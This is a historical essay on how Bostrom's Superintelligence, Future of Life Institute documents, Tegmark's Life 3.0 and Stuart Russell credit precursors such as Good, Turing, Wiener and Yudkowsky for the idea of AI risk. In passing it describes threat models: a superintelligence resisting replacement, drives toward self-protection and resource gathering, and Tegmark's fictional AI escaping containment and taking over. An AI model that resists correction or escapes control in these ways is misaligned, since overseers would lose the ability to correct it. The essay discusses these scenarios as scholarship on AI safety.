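An earlier list of Turing, Wiener and Good could still turn up, perhaps in a lecture or in private correspondence. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed ideas first proposed on the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991. Its subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so only the recipients would know if a message from, say, 1994 named all three. Muehlhauser thought the agreement covered everything before 1998, until Wei Dai found messages from 1996 and 1997 in the public archive.

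## Superintelligence (2014) and its choice of I. J. Good

In the main text of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014), then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, named only Good as a precursor. Wiener appears in an endnote, and Turing is mentioned because Good once worked for him. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review in *Futures*, called the book by far the best work on these issues to date and mentioned that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recommended it.

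The book's argument doesn't depend on a precursor, and Bostrom presents it in the preface without citing anyone. He points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on us than on them, and that our fate would depend in the same way on a machine more intelligent than we are. We would have the advantage of building it, but we would probably get only one chance, because a superintelligence with bad goals would stop us from replacing it. The history comes in chapter 1, where he has to persuade readers that a subject with a poor reputation deserves their time.

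### How the passage leads up to Good

The first person Bostrom names in chapter 1 is the economist Robin Hanson, who estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double about every two weeks. Bostrom doesn't want to base his argument on growth curves, though, and moves on to the singularity.

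Bostrom gives Vinge and Ray Kurzweil one sentence. He calls Vinge's essay "seminal", but only for starting to popularize the idea of a singularity. He complains that people have used the word in too many senses and that it has picked up "techno-utopian connotations", so he drops it. He keeps the idea of an intelligence explosion, which was Good's term.

Bostrom had good reasons to drop Vinge's word, "singularity," and MIRI had run into the same confusion over the word with its FAQ. But the choice also shifted credit from Vinge, who had described the danger, to Good, who had described the mechanism. Vinge's warning was much closer than Good's 1965 paper to what Bostrom himself feared.

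Bostrom next notes that people have expected machines as intelligent as humans since the 1940s, often in about twenty years, and that the expected date has receded by a year every year. He suggests that twenty years suits forecasters because it is close enough to get attention and about as long as they have left in their careers. He argues that AI proved harder than the forecasters thought, but that this doesn't make it impossible. When machines do reach the human level, he adds, they may go straight past it. He says Good "might have been the first" to set out this scenario.

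Bostrom introduces Good as a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime codebreaking team. This quickly explains who Good was, since most readers in 2014 would have known Turing's name but not Good's. It also lends Good some of Turing's standing, though codebreaking has no bearing on whether machines will improve themselves. Bostrom could have mentioned instead that the two men had talked about intelligent machines at Bletchley Park, which is more relevant. The only work by Turing in Bostrom's bibliography is the 1950 paper, which he uses in chapter 2 for Turing's suggestion that one might build a machine with the mind of a child and then educate it.

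Bostrom calls Good's 1965 passage "oft-quoted", so he wasn't claiming to have rediscovered it. He keeps Good's condition that the machine be docile but, like Vinge, drops the references to three earlier papers without marking the omission. He also leaves out Good's opening sentence about survival.

Bostrom also leaves out Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. This omission is odder, because he is discussing failed forecasts at this point and quotes two by the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky in an endnote. He probably wasn't protecting Good, because in a later note on chess he quotes Good's 1976 opinion that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of ultraintelligence. By 2014 chess programs had been beating grandmasters for years, but nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine.

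Bostrom credits Good with describing an intelligence explosion in 1965, but doesn't claim that Good was warning about it. Bostrom himself adds that it may seem obvious *now* that such an explosion would bring existential risks. This is more careful than calling the 1965 paper an early alarm.

### Bostrom's model of the explosion

Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion once machines could design better machines. In chapter 4, Bostrom gives his own analysis of how fast one might happen. In his model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals "optimization power" (the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve).

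At first, people supply most of the effort to improve the system. Past what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system supplies most of it, so more intelligence means more effort, which produces more intelligence. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion too, the two cancel out and intelligence grows at a constant rate. Whether there is an explosion therefore depends on how quickly the work gets harder, and we can't tell that from Good's paragraph.

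Brundage collected several doubts about this. Hanson argued that "intelligence" is just our name for being good at many mental tasks through many separate skills, so it can't be improved in any one place, and one project is unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it advance faster. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, suggested that growing complexity may limit both machines and people, which might be why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent despite having bigger brains than ours. Bostrom granted that a slow takeoff was possible. The quotation from Good shows that the argument was half a century old, but it doesn't answer any of these objections.

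### The founders' silence

Immediately after discussing Good, Bostrom turns to the pioneers of AI in general. He writes that they believed machines as intelligent as people were close, but mostly didn't consider that machines might surpass people or that their own work might be risky. They gave "no lip service" to safety, let alone serious thought, which he finds astonishing even by the standards of the time.

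The best support for this complaint comes just after it, where Bostrom quotes the proposal for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which people often treat as the start of the field. The proposal describes an attempt to find out how to make machines that "improve themselves". The part he quotes contains no hint that this might be dangerous.

Citing Good and Turing shows that the idea is old and respectable, but the book is necessary because the danger has been neglected. Bostrom argues against what he calls the "null hypothesis", that we can safely ignore superintelligence for the time being. Experts' lack of concern might support that hypothesis if they had looked into the danger and found nothing, but it is weak evidence if they never looked. Bostrom returns to neglect in the last chapter, where he advises people to choose problems on which a little extra effort makes a large difference.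 He recommends strategic analysis of the machine intelligence revolution partly because the field "has been little prospected".

The founders in chapter 1 mostly never think of the problem, but the sparrows in the fable at the front of the book are warned about it and put it off. They decide to raise an owl to help them. One of them, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they shouldn't first learn how to tame owls, and an elder replies that finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start there. Bostrom dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

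People who cite Turing, Wiener and Good today usually argue that the founders saw the danger, so we should take it seriously. Bostrom argues that the founders missed it, so somebody has to make a start. Both claims could be true, because a few people can speak up while the rest of their profession ignores the matter. The answer also depends on who counts as a founder, since none of the three took part in the Dartmouth workshop, and Turing had died two years before it. But Bostrom's phrase "no lip service", read literally, rules out even one founder who warned of the danger.

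Bostrom may well be right about most early AI researchers, but he doesn't survey what they wrote, and without a survey it is hard to show that they were silent about the danger. Several counterexamples come from a single decade. Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control, Good raised the extermination of the human race in 1959, and Wiener published his article in *Science* in 1960. Samuel, who had been at Dartmouth, replied to Wiener in the same journal within months. His reply counts against Bostrom's claim because it considered the danger and gave reasons for dismissing it. Bostrom's bibliography lists only one work by Samuel, his 1959 paper on the checkers program. Bostrom left the wording of the passage unchanged in the 2016 paperback.

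Burden (2023), a chapter in *The Era of Global Risk*, gives a more continuous history. It treats the alignment problem, roughly how to get an AI to pursue the goals we want it to, as a refinement of worries already found in *Frankenstein*, Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and Butler's letter. It uses Turing as an example of how speculative most thinking on the subject was before about 2000, rather than as a prophet, and quotes his admission in the 1950 paper that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. Its account, in which the founders discussed such things but only loosely, fits Turing's two broadcasts rather well.

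### The exceptions in note 11

Bostrom lists some people who had spoken up in endnote 11, attached to the sentence about risk. The first is Wiener, who "did have some qualms". Bostrom quotes his sentence about the purpose we put into a machine, including the condition that we can't efficiently interfere with it once it has started.

The next is Ed Fredkin, a computer scientist who discussed his worries about superintelligent AI in an interview that Pamela McCorduck described in her 1979 history of the field. Good is third, and by 1970 he was writing about the risks and calling for an association to deal with them. The last is Minsky, one of the field's founders, who by 1984 had written about many of the key worries in an afterword to Vinge's science fiction book *True Names*. Bostrom gives Vinge half a sentence.

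The note is better history than the main text because it doesn't attribute Good's worries about risk to the 1965 paper, and it shows that Minsky's outlook changed. Bostrom quotes Minsky's 1967 prediction that AI would be substantially solved within a generation in note 7, and describes him as worried in note 11. Both of Good's papers cited in the note were already in Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline, and Muehlhauser commented on Bostrom's manuscript, so Bostrom may have found them there. But Wiener, Fredkin and Minsky have no entries in the timeline, so he must have had other sources.

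The note omits Turing, the most famous exception to the silence Bostrom was describing. Muehlhauser had quoted the end of Turing's 1951 talk two years earlier, so at least one close reader of the manuscript certainly knew of it. Perhaps Bostrom didn't take the broadcast seriously, or nobody thought of it.

The main text makes a stronger claim because Bostrom put the exceptions in a note. He qualifies his first two sentences about the pioneers with "mostly" and "for the most part", and he says in the preface that he placed all such qualifiers deliberately. But he denies without qualification that the pioneers paid even lip service to any "ethical qualm", while in the note he attributes "some qualms" to Wiener.

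Bostrom says in the preface that the endnotes, which run to more than forty pages, contain a lot of detail, but he jokes in the first note that not all of them contain useful information. Many people will have read "no lip service" and never turned to note 11. Of the exceptions listed there, only Wiener's article comes from the first decade or so after Dartmouth, and the later ones do little to weaken a complaint about the field's early days.

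Bostrom put other parts of the history in the notes too. Note 2 contains von Neumann's remark about an approaching singularity, and note 4 contains only references to Vinge's 1993 essay and a 2005 book by Kurzweil. In note 12, Bostrom supports his remark about the founders' astonishing silence by inviting the reader to compare a work by Yudkowsky, who had worked with him and already shared his concern. Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* that the greatest danger of AI is that people think they understand it when they don't. That chapter appeared in a volume that Bostrom co-edited.

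### The people he thanked and cited

Bostrom thanks sixty people for discussions that helped clarify his thinking. They include Yudkowsky, Hanson, Drexler, Tallinn, Russell, Musk, Chalmers, Salamon, Price, Rees and the physicist Max Tegmark. Muehlhauser is one of eleven people he thanks for especially detailed comments.

Bostrom's own account of who influenced him is good evidence, but it isn't very precise. He lists the names alphabetically and gives the chess champion Garry Kasparov the same thanks as Yudkowsky. He also admits that the influences were "too many to fully document". The bibliography gives a better idea of whose work he used.

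| Author | Entries in the bibliography | Main use in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 11 | Economic growth, and worlds with many competing machines |
| Yudkowsky | 9, plus 1 with Bostrom | Chapters 4, 6, 7, 12 and 13 |
| Good | 4 | The passage in chapter 1, and endnotes |
| Steve Omohundro | 3 | Goals that almost any advanced AI would pursue |
| Turing | 1 | How one might build a machine that learns |
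| Wiener | 1 | Endnote 11 |

These counts are a rough measure, since one entry can matter more than ten. Hanson has the most entries, but he rejected the idea that one project could suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world, so a long list of citations doesn't imply agreement. One of Good's four entries is the 1976 remark about chess. Still, Yudkowsky has ten entries, more than Good, Turing and Wiener combined, and MIRI published at least eight of the works in the bibliography.

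Bostrom also uses Yudkowsky's ideas much more than Good's in the book. In chapter 4, as Brundage notes, he follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that Einstein is closer in intelligence to a village idiot than to a superintelligence. Chapter 6 includes Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI begins to act in the physical world by ordering DNA through the post. Bostrom also draws on him in chapter 7 to describe the mistake of imagining that alien minds have human desires, and in chapter 12 to describe a design for an AI that wants to be friendly.

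Bostrom relies on Yudkowsky most in Chapter 13, which deals with "indirect normativity". This means giving a machine a way to work out the right goals instead of writing the goals down for it. Much of the chapter examines Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for this, "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, the machine would do what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we wish we were. Bostrom worked from this proposal, but he writes in note 11 that Good's 1982 article "foreshadows" some of these ideas.

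Omohundro, a computer scientist, gets less credit than one might expect. He argued in 2008 that almost any advanced AI would tend to protect itself, preserve its goals and gather resources, whatever its ultimate purpose. Bostrom makes a similar argument in chapter 7, and it is one of his main reasons for thinking that a superintelligence would be dangerous by default. He cites Omohundro but does not thank him in the book. Omohundro also has no entry in the index, though the index is not a reliable guide to who mattered. It has an entry for Minsky that includes the page with note 11, but none for Wiener or Fredkin, who appear in the same note.

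When Brundage described the earlier literature, he named Omohundro's 2008 paper, a 2012 volume of essays on the singularity and Barrat's book. He didn't mention Good, Turing or Wiener. His list is probably closer to what specialists were reading before 2014 than the history in chapter 1 is.

There is little sign that Good led Bostrom to the subject. Bostrom took the term "intelligence explosion" from Good and used it throughout the book. But when he defines superintelligence, he notes that the definition resembles those in two of his own earlier papers, compares it with one by the AI researcher Shane Legg, and only then adds that it is "very similar" to Good's. He doesn't say when he first read Good, or that reading him changed his mind.

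Bostrom was open about all of this. Yudkowsky's name is in the acknowledgments, text, notes, bibliography and index, and a reader could find the main influences in an afternoon. Bostrom presented Good only as someone who may have had the idea first, not as his teacher. But in his history, he overstated the founders' silence in the text and left the evidence against that claim in the notes.

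## The Future of Life Institute and Life 3.0, 2014 to 2017

In April 2014, a few months before *Superintelligence* came out, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell published a short article about the risks of AI. It was an early project of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that Tegmark had founded that spring with Jaan Tallinn and three others. FLI later held a conference in Puerto Rico, published an open letter and a paper on research priorities, and put up a web page explaining the subject to the public. Tegmark then told the story in a popular book, *Life 3.0*. He and his colleagues cited Good in almost all of these texts, but Turing appears only in the book.

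### The article of April 2014

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes how the article came about. About thirty students, professors and others from the Boston area met at his house on 15 March 2014 and agreed that FLI's first major goal should be to help make AI safety research mainstream. Wilczek suggested an opinion piece to make the issue harder to ignore. Tegmark recruited Hawking, a fellow physicist, and Russell, whom he had not yet met. *The New York Times* and many other American newspapers turned the piece down, so he posted it on his *Huffington Post* blog, and Arianna Huffington put it at the top of the front page. Tegmark believes the placement got the press writing about AI safety for months and drew in technology leaders such as Elon Musk and Bill Gates.

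Hawking and his three co-authors also had a news hook, because *Transcendence*, a science fiction film starring Johnny Depp, was in cinemas. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, the version of their article that *The Independent* printed, began with the film and warned that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". Good had remarked in 1965 that people seldom made his point outside science fiction, and half a century later the four used a science fiction film to get it into the newspapers.

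They covered the precursors in half a sentence, writing that, "as Irving Good realised in 1965", machines with superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design, triggering what Vinge called a singularity and Depp's character calls transcendence. They did not mention Turing or Wiener.

They also didn't explain who Good was. Bostrom had introduced him as a member of Turing's codebreaking team, but the article gave only his name and a year. The four had reputations of their own and hardly needed his. The author note lists Hawking's prize for work on quantum gravity, Wilczek's Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force, and the textbook by Russell, the only one of the four who worked on AI for a living. *The Independent* put Hawking's name in the headline, and CSER, the Cambridge centre that Price, Rees and Tallinn had set up, promoted the article as the work of three of its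 advisers and a "Nobel Laureate".

The article does include one argument from physics, which is that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. That is a decent reason to think superhuman machines are possible, but it doesn't show that they would go on improving themselves. The four supported that claim only by writing that Good had "realised" it, which presents his conjecture as fact.

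Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues at MIRI also began *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* with Good in 1965, but they chose a more careful verb, writing that he "proposed" that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. They called their employer the Singularity Institute, so the text dates from before its 2013 name change. MIRI therefore had an established habit of opening with Good before FLI existed, though Tegmark and his co-authors could also have picked it up from Vinge, Chalmers or the Cambridge announcement.

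Hawking and his co-authors listed MIRI as one of four nonprofit institutes doing serious research on the problem. Bostrom's institute and FLI were also among the four, but the article named neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky. Tegmark's biographical note mentions his post at MIT and his book on physics but not that he had just founded FLI, so readers of *The Independent* could easily have thought the recommendation came from an outsider.

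### FLI's first documents

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its conference on 2–4 January 2015, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. FLI's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed on 11 January. A longer paper with nearly the same title accompanied it, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. Daniel Dewey was a research fellow at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The three revised the paper for *AI Magazine*, and the revised version is also online as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016). FLI's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* is an undated web page for the general public.

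Readers of these texts would have met the following names, leaving aside those with no bearing on the history of the idea.

| Document | In the main text | Only in the references, reading list or signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter | The 2008–09 AAAI panel | Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Omohundro, as signatories |
| Priorities paper, January 2015 | The AAAI panel, MIRI, Bostrom | Good, Vinge, Chalmers, Omohundro |
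| Priorities paper, magazine version | The AAAI panel, MIRI, Bostrom | The same four, and Yudkowsky as a co-author |
| Public web page | Good | Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Bostrom |

### The letter and the AAAI panel

In the letter, FLI called for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, so that they do what we want them to do. It cited no early thinker in support and mentioned only one specific predecessor, the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society for AI researchers, convened in 2008–09.

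The choice makes sense given the people FLI was trying to persuade. According to Tegmark, mainstream AI researchers had often dismissed talk of risk as Luddite scaremongering, and many who worried kept quiet for fear of looking alarmist. A panel run by their own professional society might reassure them more than a paper from 1965 would, especially as both of the panel's chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, had signed the letter.

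The order of the signatures fits this aim too. On FLI's list of prominent signatories, AI researchers and people running AI companies fill the first thirty-five places, starting with Russell and Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI. Omohundro is 29th, listed as an "AI researcher". Tallinn and Musk come next, Bostrom is 45th and Yudkowsky 48th. When *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter that December, it credited the first ten people on FLI's list as authors, in the same order (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015). Tegmark isn't one of them, though the letter names him as the contact for questions.

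The first announcements differed slightly in whom they mentioned. Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), written for FLI, said that "top AI researchers from industry and academia" had signed. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) listed Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser as well, describing them separately as AI safety researchers. Yudkowsky's involvement was therefore public, but it wasn't why the letter made news.

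### Good and Vinge as footnotes

In the priorities paper, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark divided the work into verification, validity, security and control. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements. Such a proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A verified system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ was the wrong thing to require. In an example the paper took from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when it should have been told to keep the floor clean, so it keeps dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

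This is a question of validity, and Wiener's bottle factory goes wrong in the same way. The paper's 95 references include neither Wiener nor Turing. Wiener's warning about the purpose we put into a machine would have fitted well in the section on validity, but the three authors were evidently able to explain the problem, at least to other researchers, without citing a famous precursor.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* cites Good's 1965 paper and Vinge's 1993 essay only once, together and by number. The citation supports the narrow point that we may one day need to verify systems which "modify, extend, or improve themselves". This is difficult because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system can't establish in the obvious way that another system much like it is reliable. On this difficulty the paper cites, among other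 work, *Vingean Reflection*, a report from MIRI, where people had turned Good and Vinge's idea of a self-improving machine into a problem in logic.

The paper no longer mentions Good when it discusses the intelligence explosion by name. It refers readers interested in the theory to Chalmers and Bostrom, and quotes the AAAI panel, FLI's favourite precedent. The panel's members reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", the idea for which other writers praise Good. They still wanted more research on how to understand the behaviour of complex systems and how to define an intelligence explosion.

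Quoting the doubts was honest, and it also suited the argument, because even a sceptic could agree with what the authors claimed. They said only that the chance of AI surpassing people at most mental tasks was too large to ignore, and compared the research they wanted to insuring a house against fire. As historical precedents, they cited two eminent men who had been wrong: the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, and the Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. In the magazine version they added that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours after Rutherford's remark.

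A precursor list shows that somebody clever once believed in the danger, while the examples of Rutherford and Woolley show that clever people can be wrong to rule something out. Both methods let an author pick the cases, so neither shows how often prophets or sceptics are right. But the authors concluded only that nobody should be very confident that machines won't get there, and two cases give that conclusion some support.

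The paper draws on MIRI much more than on Good. It cites six of the institute's technical reports, on subjects such as how a machine could learn human values, and names MIRI in the text as one of the groups that had begun work on superintelligence. It also thanks Muehlhauser for feedback. It cites Omohundro's 2007 talk several times, always beside a paper by Bostrom, when discussing the goals that almost any advanced AI would pursue.

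Yudkowsky's case shows that counting names can be misleading. He co-wrote two of the works in the references, including one on "corrigible" systems, meaning machines that wouldn't resist when people tried to switch them off or change their goals. The January version gives only the first author of each work followed by "et al.", so his name doesn't appear. The December version, in *AI Magazine*, lists every author, so his name appears twice. This difference could come from citation style alone, without anyone deciding to omit or restore his name. Neither version cites the 2008 chapter he wrote alone.

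The magazine version also adds a passage to its conclusion in which the authors "vigorously contest" the charge that their agenda is anti-AI. Critics had apparently been making that charge during the year.

### Good on FLI's public page

FLI's public page returns Good to the main text and omits the AAAI panel. FLI credits him with pointing out in 1965 that designing smarter AI systems is itself a cognitive task, and adds that a machine better than us at all such tasks "could potentially" improve itself repeatedly and leave human intellect far behind.

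This is more careful than the 2014 article. FLI now uses "pointed out" only for Good's premise, which is hard to deny, and presents the explosion as a possibility. It attributes the worry that creating such a machine might be the last event in human history to "some experts", whom it doesn't name at that point. FLI therefore credits Good with the mechanism but not the warning, which is a fair interpretation of his 1965 paper and close to Vinge's reading of it.

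FLI cited people then living as evidence that people are worried about AI. It named Hawking, Musk, Gates and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. It also drew on expert opinion from its Puerto Rico conference, where a poll of AI researchers gave a median guess of 2045 for human-level AI, though some guessed hundreds of years or more.

FLI's page presents the founders of AI as bad forecasters. To show that people have over-hyped AI before, it quotes the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues expected ten men to make significant progress in two months. Bostrom had quoted the same proposal to show that the founders planned self-improving machines without mentioning danger. The page doesn't cite any of the founders as an early worrier, though FLI could have found Minsky in Bostrom's endnote.

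Two of Yudkowsky's essays appear in the reading list under the heading "Essays by AI Researchers". FLI has clearly revised the list since 2017, because it includes *Life 3.0*. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter is there too, but FLI credits it only to "MIRI". This looks more like carelessness than a slight, since the list gives no author for Omohundro's paper on the basic drives of AI systems or for one of Bostrom's. The list also includes the chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) and Muehlhauser's series on AI risk and opportunity. The main text names only Good as a precursor, but readers who followed those links would have found much fuller accounts of who had written about the subject before, including Turing.

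### The Omega team's belief in Good

Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* with a story about the Omega Team, a secret group at a technology company that builds an AI called Prometheus. The team concentrates on making Prometheus good at programming AI systems because they "had bought the intelligence explosion argument" that Good made in 1965. Tegmark then quotes Good's passage, from its definition of an ultraintelligent machine to its condition that the machine be docile.

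In the story, they turn out to be right. The team starts Prometheus at nine o'clock on a Friday morning, when it is slightly worse than they are at programming AI but vastly faster. It finishes its first redesign of itself by ten, and by two in the afternoon the fifth version has far exceeded their targets. By nightfall the tenth version is ready to do small online jobs for money, and it soon earns about a million dollars a day. Next the team has it make animated films.

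Tegmark's story vividly explains what Good meant, but its speed is Tegmark's addition, since Good's passage gives no timetable for the explosion. Tegmark decides how hard each improvement is in the story, and he keeps that difficulty, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, low. Readers therefore see a fast explosion without being given a reason to expect one. He discusses the question of speed separately in chapter 4, "Intelligence Explosion?", which includes a section on slower takeoffs.

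The Omegas also treat Good's paper as a reason to build the machine, a reading rarely found in lists of precursors. They think that if they don't build it first, someone less idealistic will, and Tegmark compares them to the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project. In this respect the fictional engineers are closer to the 1965 paper than most people who quote it as a warning. Tegmark leaves out the paper's opening sentence about survival, though it would have fit their reasoning.

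They don't rely on Good's docility condition, however. Because they can't tell how Prometheus's goals will change as it improves, they keep it off the internet and run the programs it writes inside a sealed simulated computer called Pandora's Box. They even decide against selling computer games, since a game has to run on the customer's machine and might let Prometheus out. This is close to the confinement that Vinge argued in 1993 would fail. Tegmark seems to have expected trouble as well, since a section of chapter 4 is titled "Prometheus Takes Over the World".

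### Turing and Good, followed by Yudkowsky

Tegmark names his precursors in chapter 1 of *Life 3.0*, after describing a meeting with Russell in a Paris café in June 2014. Russell told him that human-level AI was a real possibility this century, that a good outcome wasn't guaranteed, and that the research needed to achieve one was so hard that it should start at once. Tegmark writes that Turing and Good "first articulated" similar concerns over half a century ago, and mentions that the two men broke German codes together.

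Like Bostrom, Tegmark uses the war to connect Good with the more famous Turing. But Bostrom gave Turing no part in the idea, even in his endnote listing people who had worried about AI, whereas Tegmark puts Turing ahead of Good. Where Bostrom wrote "might have been the first" (in the extract on Bookmate), Tegmark states without qualification that the two men were first. Butler had voiced a similar concern in 1863, and Turing cited him.

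Tegmark's word "similar" is also imprecise. Turing expected machines to take control, and Good called for research on safeguards, though he did so in 1970 and not in the paper Tegmark quotes in the prelude. Neither of Turing's two broadcasts contains anything like Russell's advice to begin solving the problem now. Tegmark's sentence reasonably summarizes how old the worry is, but it makes Russell's research programme look older than it is.

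After naming Turing and Good, Tegmark turns in the next sentence to more recent work. In the past decade, he writes, the research was mainly the work of "a handful of independent thinkers who weren't professional AI researchers". He lists Yudkowsky first, followed by Bostrom and Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute. Tegmark thus credits both the distant precursors and the people who had actually been doing the work, which many precursor lists don't do, and he does so in a popular book that gives a large part to Hawking's and Musk's circle.

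*Life 3.0* credits Yudkowsky and these other thinkers, but the credit is grudging in one way. Tegmark adds that their work had little effect on most mainstream AI researchers, who were busy making their systems more intelligent. That may be accurate, but it leaves open how much Yudkowsky influenced Bostrom, who wrote the book on superintelligence, Tallinn, who paid for the conference, or Tegmark himself, who organised the letter. Tegmark also calls Yudkowsky an outsider, which contradicts the reading list on FLI's own website, where he is listed under AI researchers.

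The acknowledgments are little help in working out what Tegmark learned from whom. He thanks Tallinn, Chalmers and Nate Soares of MIRI for comments on parts of the manuscript, but not Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Russell. Since he plainly learned something from Russell, a missing name doesn't show that he learned nothing from that person.

Muehlhauser's timeline had included Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) as an early text on the risks of AI, but Tegmark credits it with inspiring "a whole generation of digital utopians", people who think digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution and almost certain to turn out well. Moravec had written both that AI threatens us and that we may need it, so each author could find support for his reading. According to SuperSummary, Tegmark also named an image in chapter 2 "Moravec's landscape". In it, rising water stands for the abilities machines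 have already acquired, and the peaks still above it stand for the abilities only humans have.

Vinge appears in chapter 1 as a guest at Puerto Rico who "coined the term 'singularity'". Vinge had pointed out that von Neumann used the word earlier, probably in another sense. In a table of definitions, Tegmark equates "singularity" with an intelligence explosion, which makes Vinge's word and Good's phrase synonyms. Bostrom had kept Good's phrase and dropped Vinge's word to avoid this kind of blurring. The same table defines Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term, as a superintelligence whose goals are aligned with ours. Tegmark gives no source for that term or any other in the table.

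### Puerto Rico as a founding event

Tegmark spends far more of the chapter on Puerto Rico than on Turing and Good. He describes how FLI, a group of outsiders, got leading AI researchers to come. It banned the press, chose a beach resort in January, charged nothing because Tallinn was paying, and gave the meeting the least alarming title it could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Russell's support mattered most, because it helped bring leaders in the field such as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind onto the organising committee.

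Tegmark writes that "a remarkable consensus emerged" at the meeting, which the organisers wrote up as the open letter. He says that what he calls the beneficial-AI movement "had started going mainstream", and cites a *Washington Post* article that named 2015 as the year AI safety research went mainstream. He left the meeting convinced that this was the most important conversation of our time, and says that is why he wrote the book.

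In Tegmark's account, Turing and Good had the worry first, a few independent thinkers kept it going without much success, and the profession took it up over three days in January 2015. He leaves out the AAAI panel, which FLI had used in the letter as proof that the profession was already interested. Including it would have weakened this account slightly, because AAAI had brought AI researchers together six years earlier to discuss the long-term future of AI.

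Tegmark was also describing his own conference, and he slightly overstates the agreement. He says the gist of the letter was that the goal of AI "should be redefined" as creating beneficial intelligence instead of undirected intelligence. The signatories had agreed only that expanded research on robust and beneficial AI was important and timely. Those at the meeting didn't all share the same fears (Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a passionate defence of digital utopianism), so the letter had to be modest for both camps to sign it.

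On the last day of the meeting, Musk pledged to fund a research programme. Galef (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, put the sum at $10 million. Tegmark prints a photograph of Musk with Dietterich moments after the pledge, as evidence against the media's picture of Musk at odds with AI researchers. He also prints a group portrait of the conference with a caption naming nearly eighty people, including Vinge, Yudkowsky, Vassar, Muehlhauser, Bostrom, Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, then an AI researcher at Google.

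## Stuart Russell's textbook, talks and Human Compatible, and the rise of Wiener

Stuart Russell was a named author of the newspaper article of April 2014 and the priorities paper of January 2015. Both cite Good, and neither mentions Wiener. In *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Wiener is the first person Russell (2019) credits with seeing the problem. Russell also explains in the book how he came to worry about AI, and none of the famous precursors plays a part in that account.

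### A campus novel and a question

Russell's parents sold their house in Birmingham, England, to David Lodge, a novelist and professor of English literature, which prompted Russell to read some of his novels. In Lodge's *Small World*, a young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent critics what follows if everyone agrees with them, and the question causes consternation. Russell realized that one could ask the leaders of AI a similar question, because they had always wanted to build machines at least as intelligent as people but had given little or no thought to what would happen if they did.

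Russell and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?". By Russell's account, the section pointed to good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion.

In the third edition, which Russell dates to 2010, he and Norvig wrote more about risk and cited more people. They quoted Good on the ultraintelligent machine and Vinge on the end of the human era, and described Yudkowsky's case for Friendly AI. Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* that many people had by then begun to wonder whether superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but that they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". He doesn't name them there, though he and Norvig had discussed one of them, Yudkowsky, in the textbook.

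By 2013 Russell was convinced that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. He doesn't say what convinced him. He got the question from the novel, but he had been asking it since at least 1995 without much alarm, so something must have changed. The outsiders may have convinced him, since he had read some of them for the textbook. The progress of deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, may also have done so. Russell says it began to produce dramatic advances around 2011.

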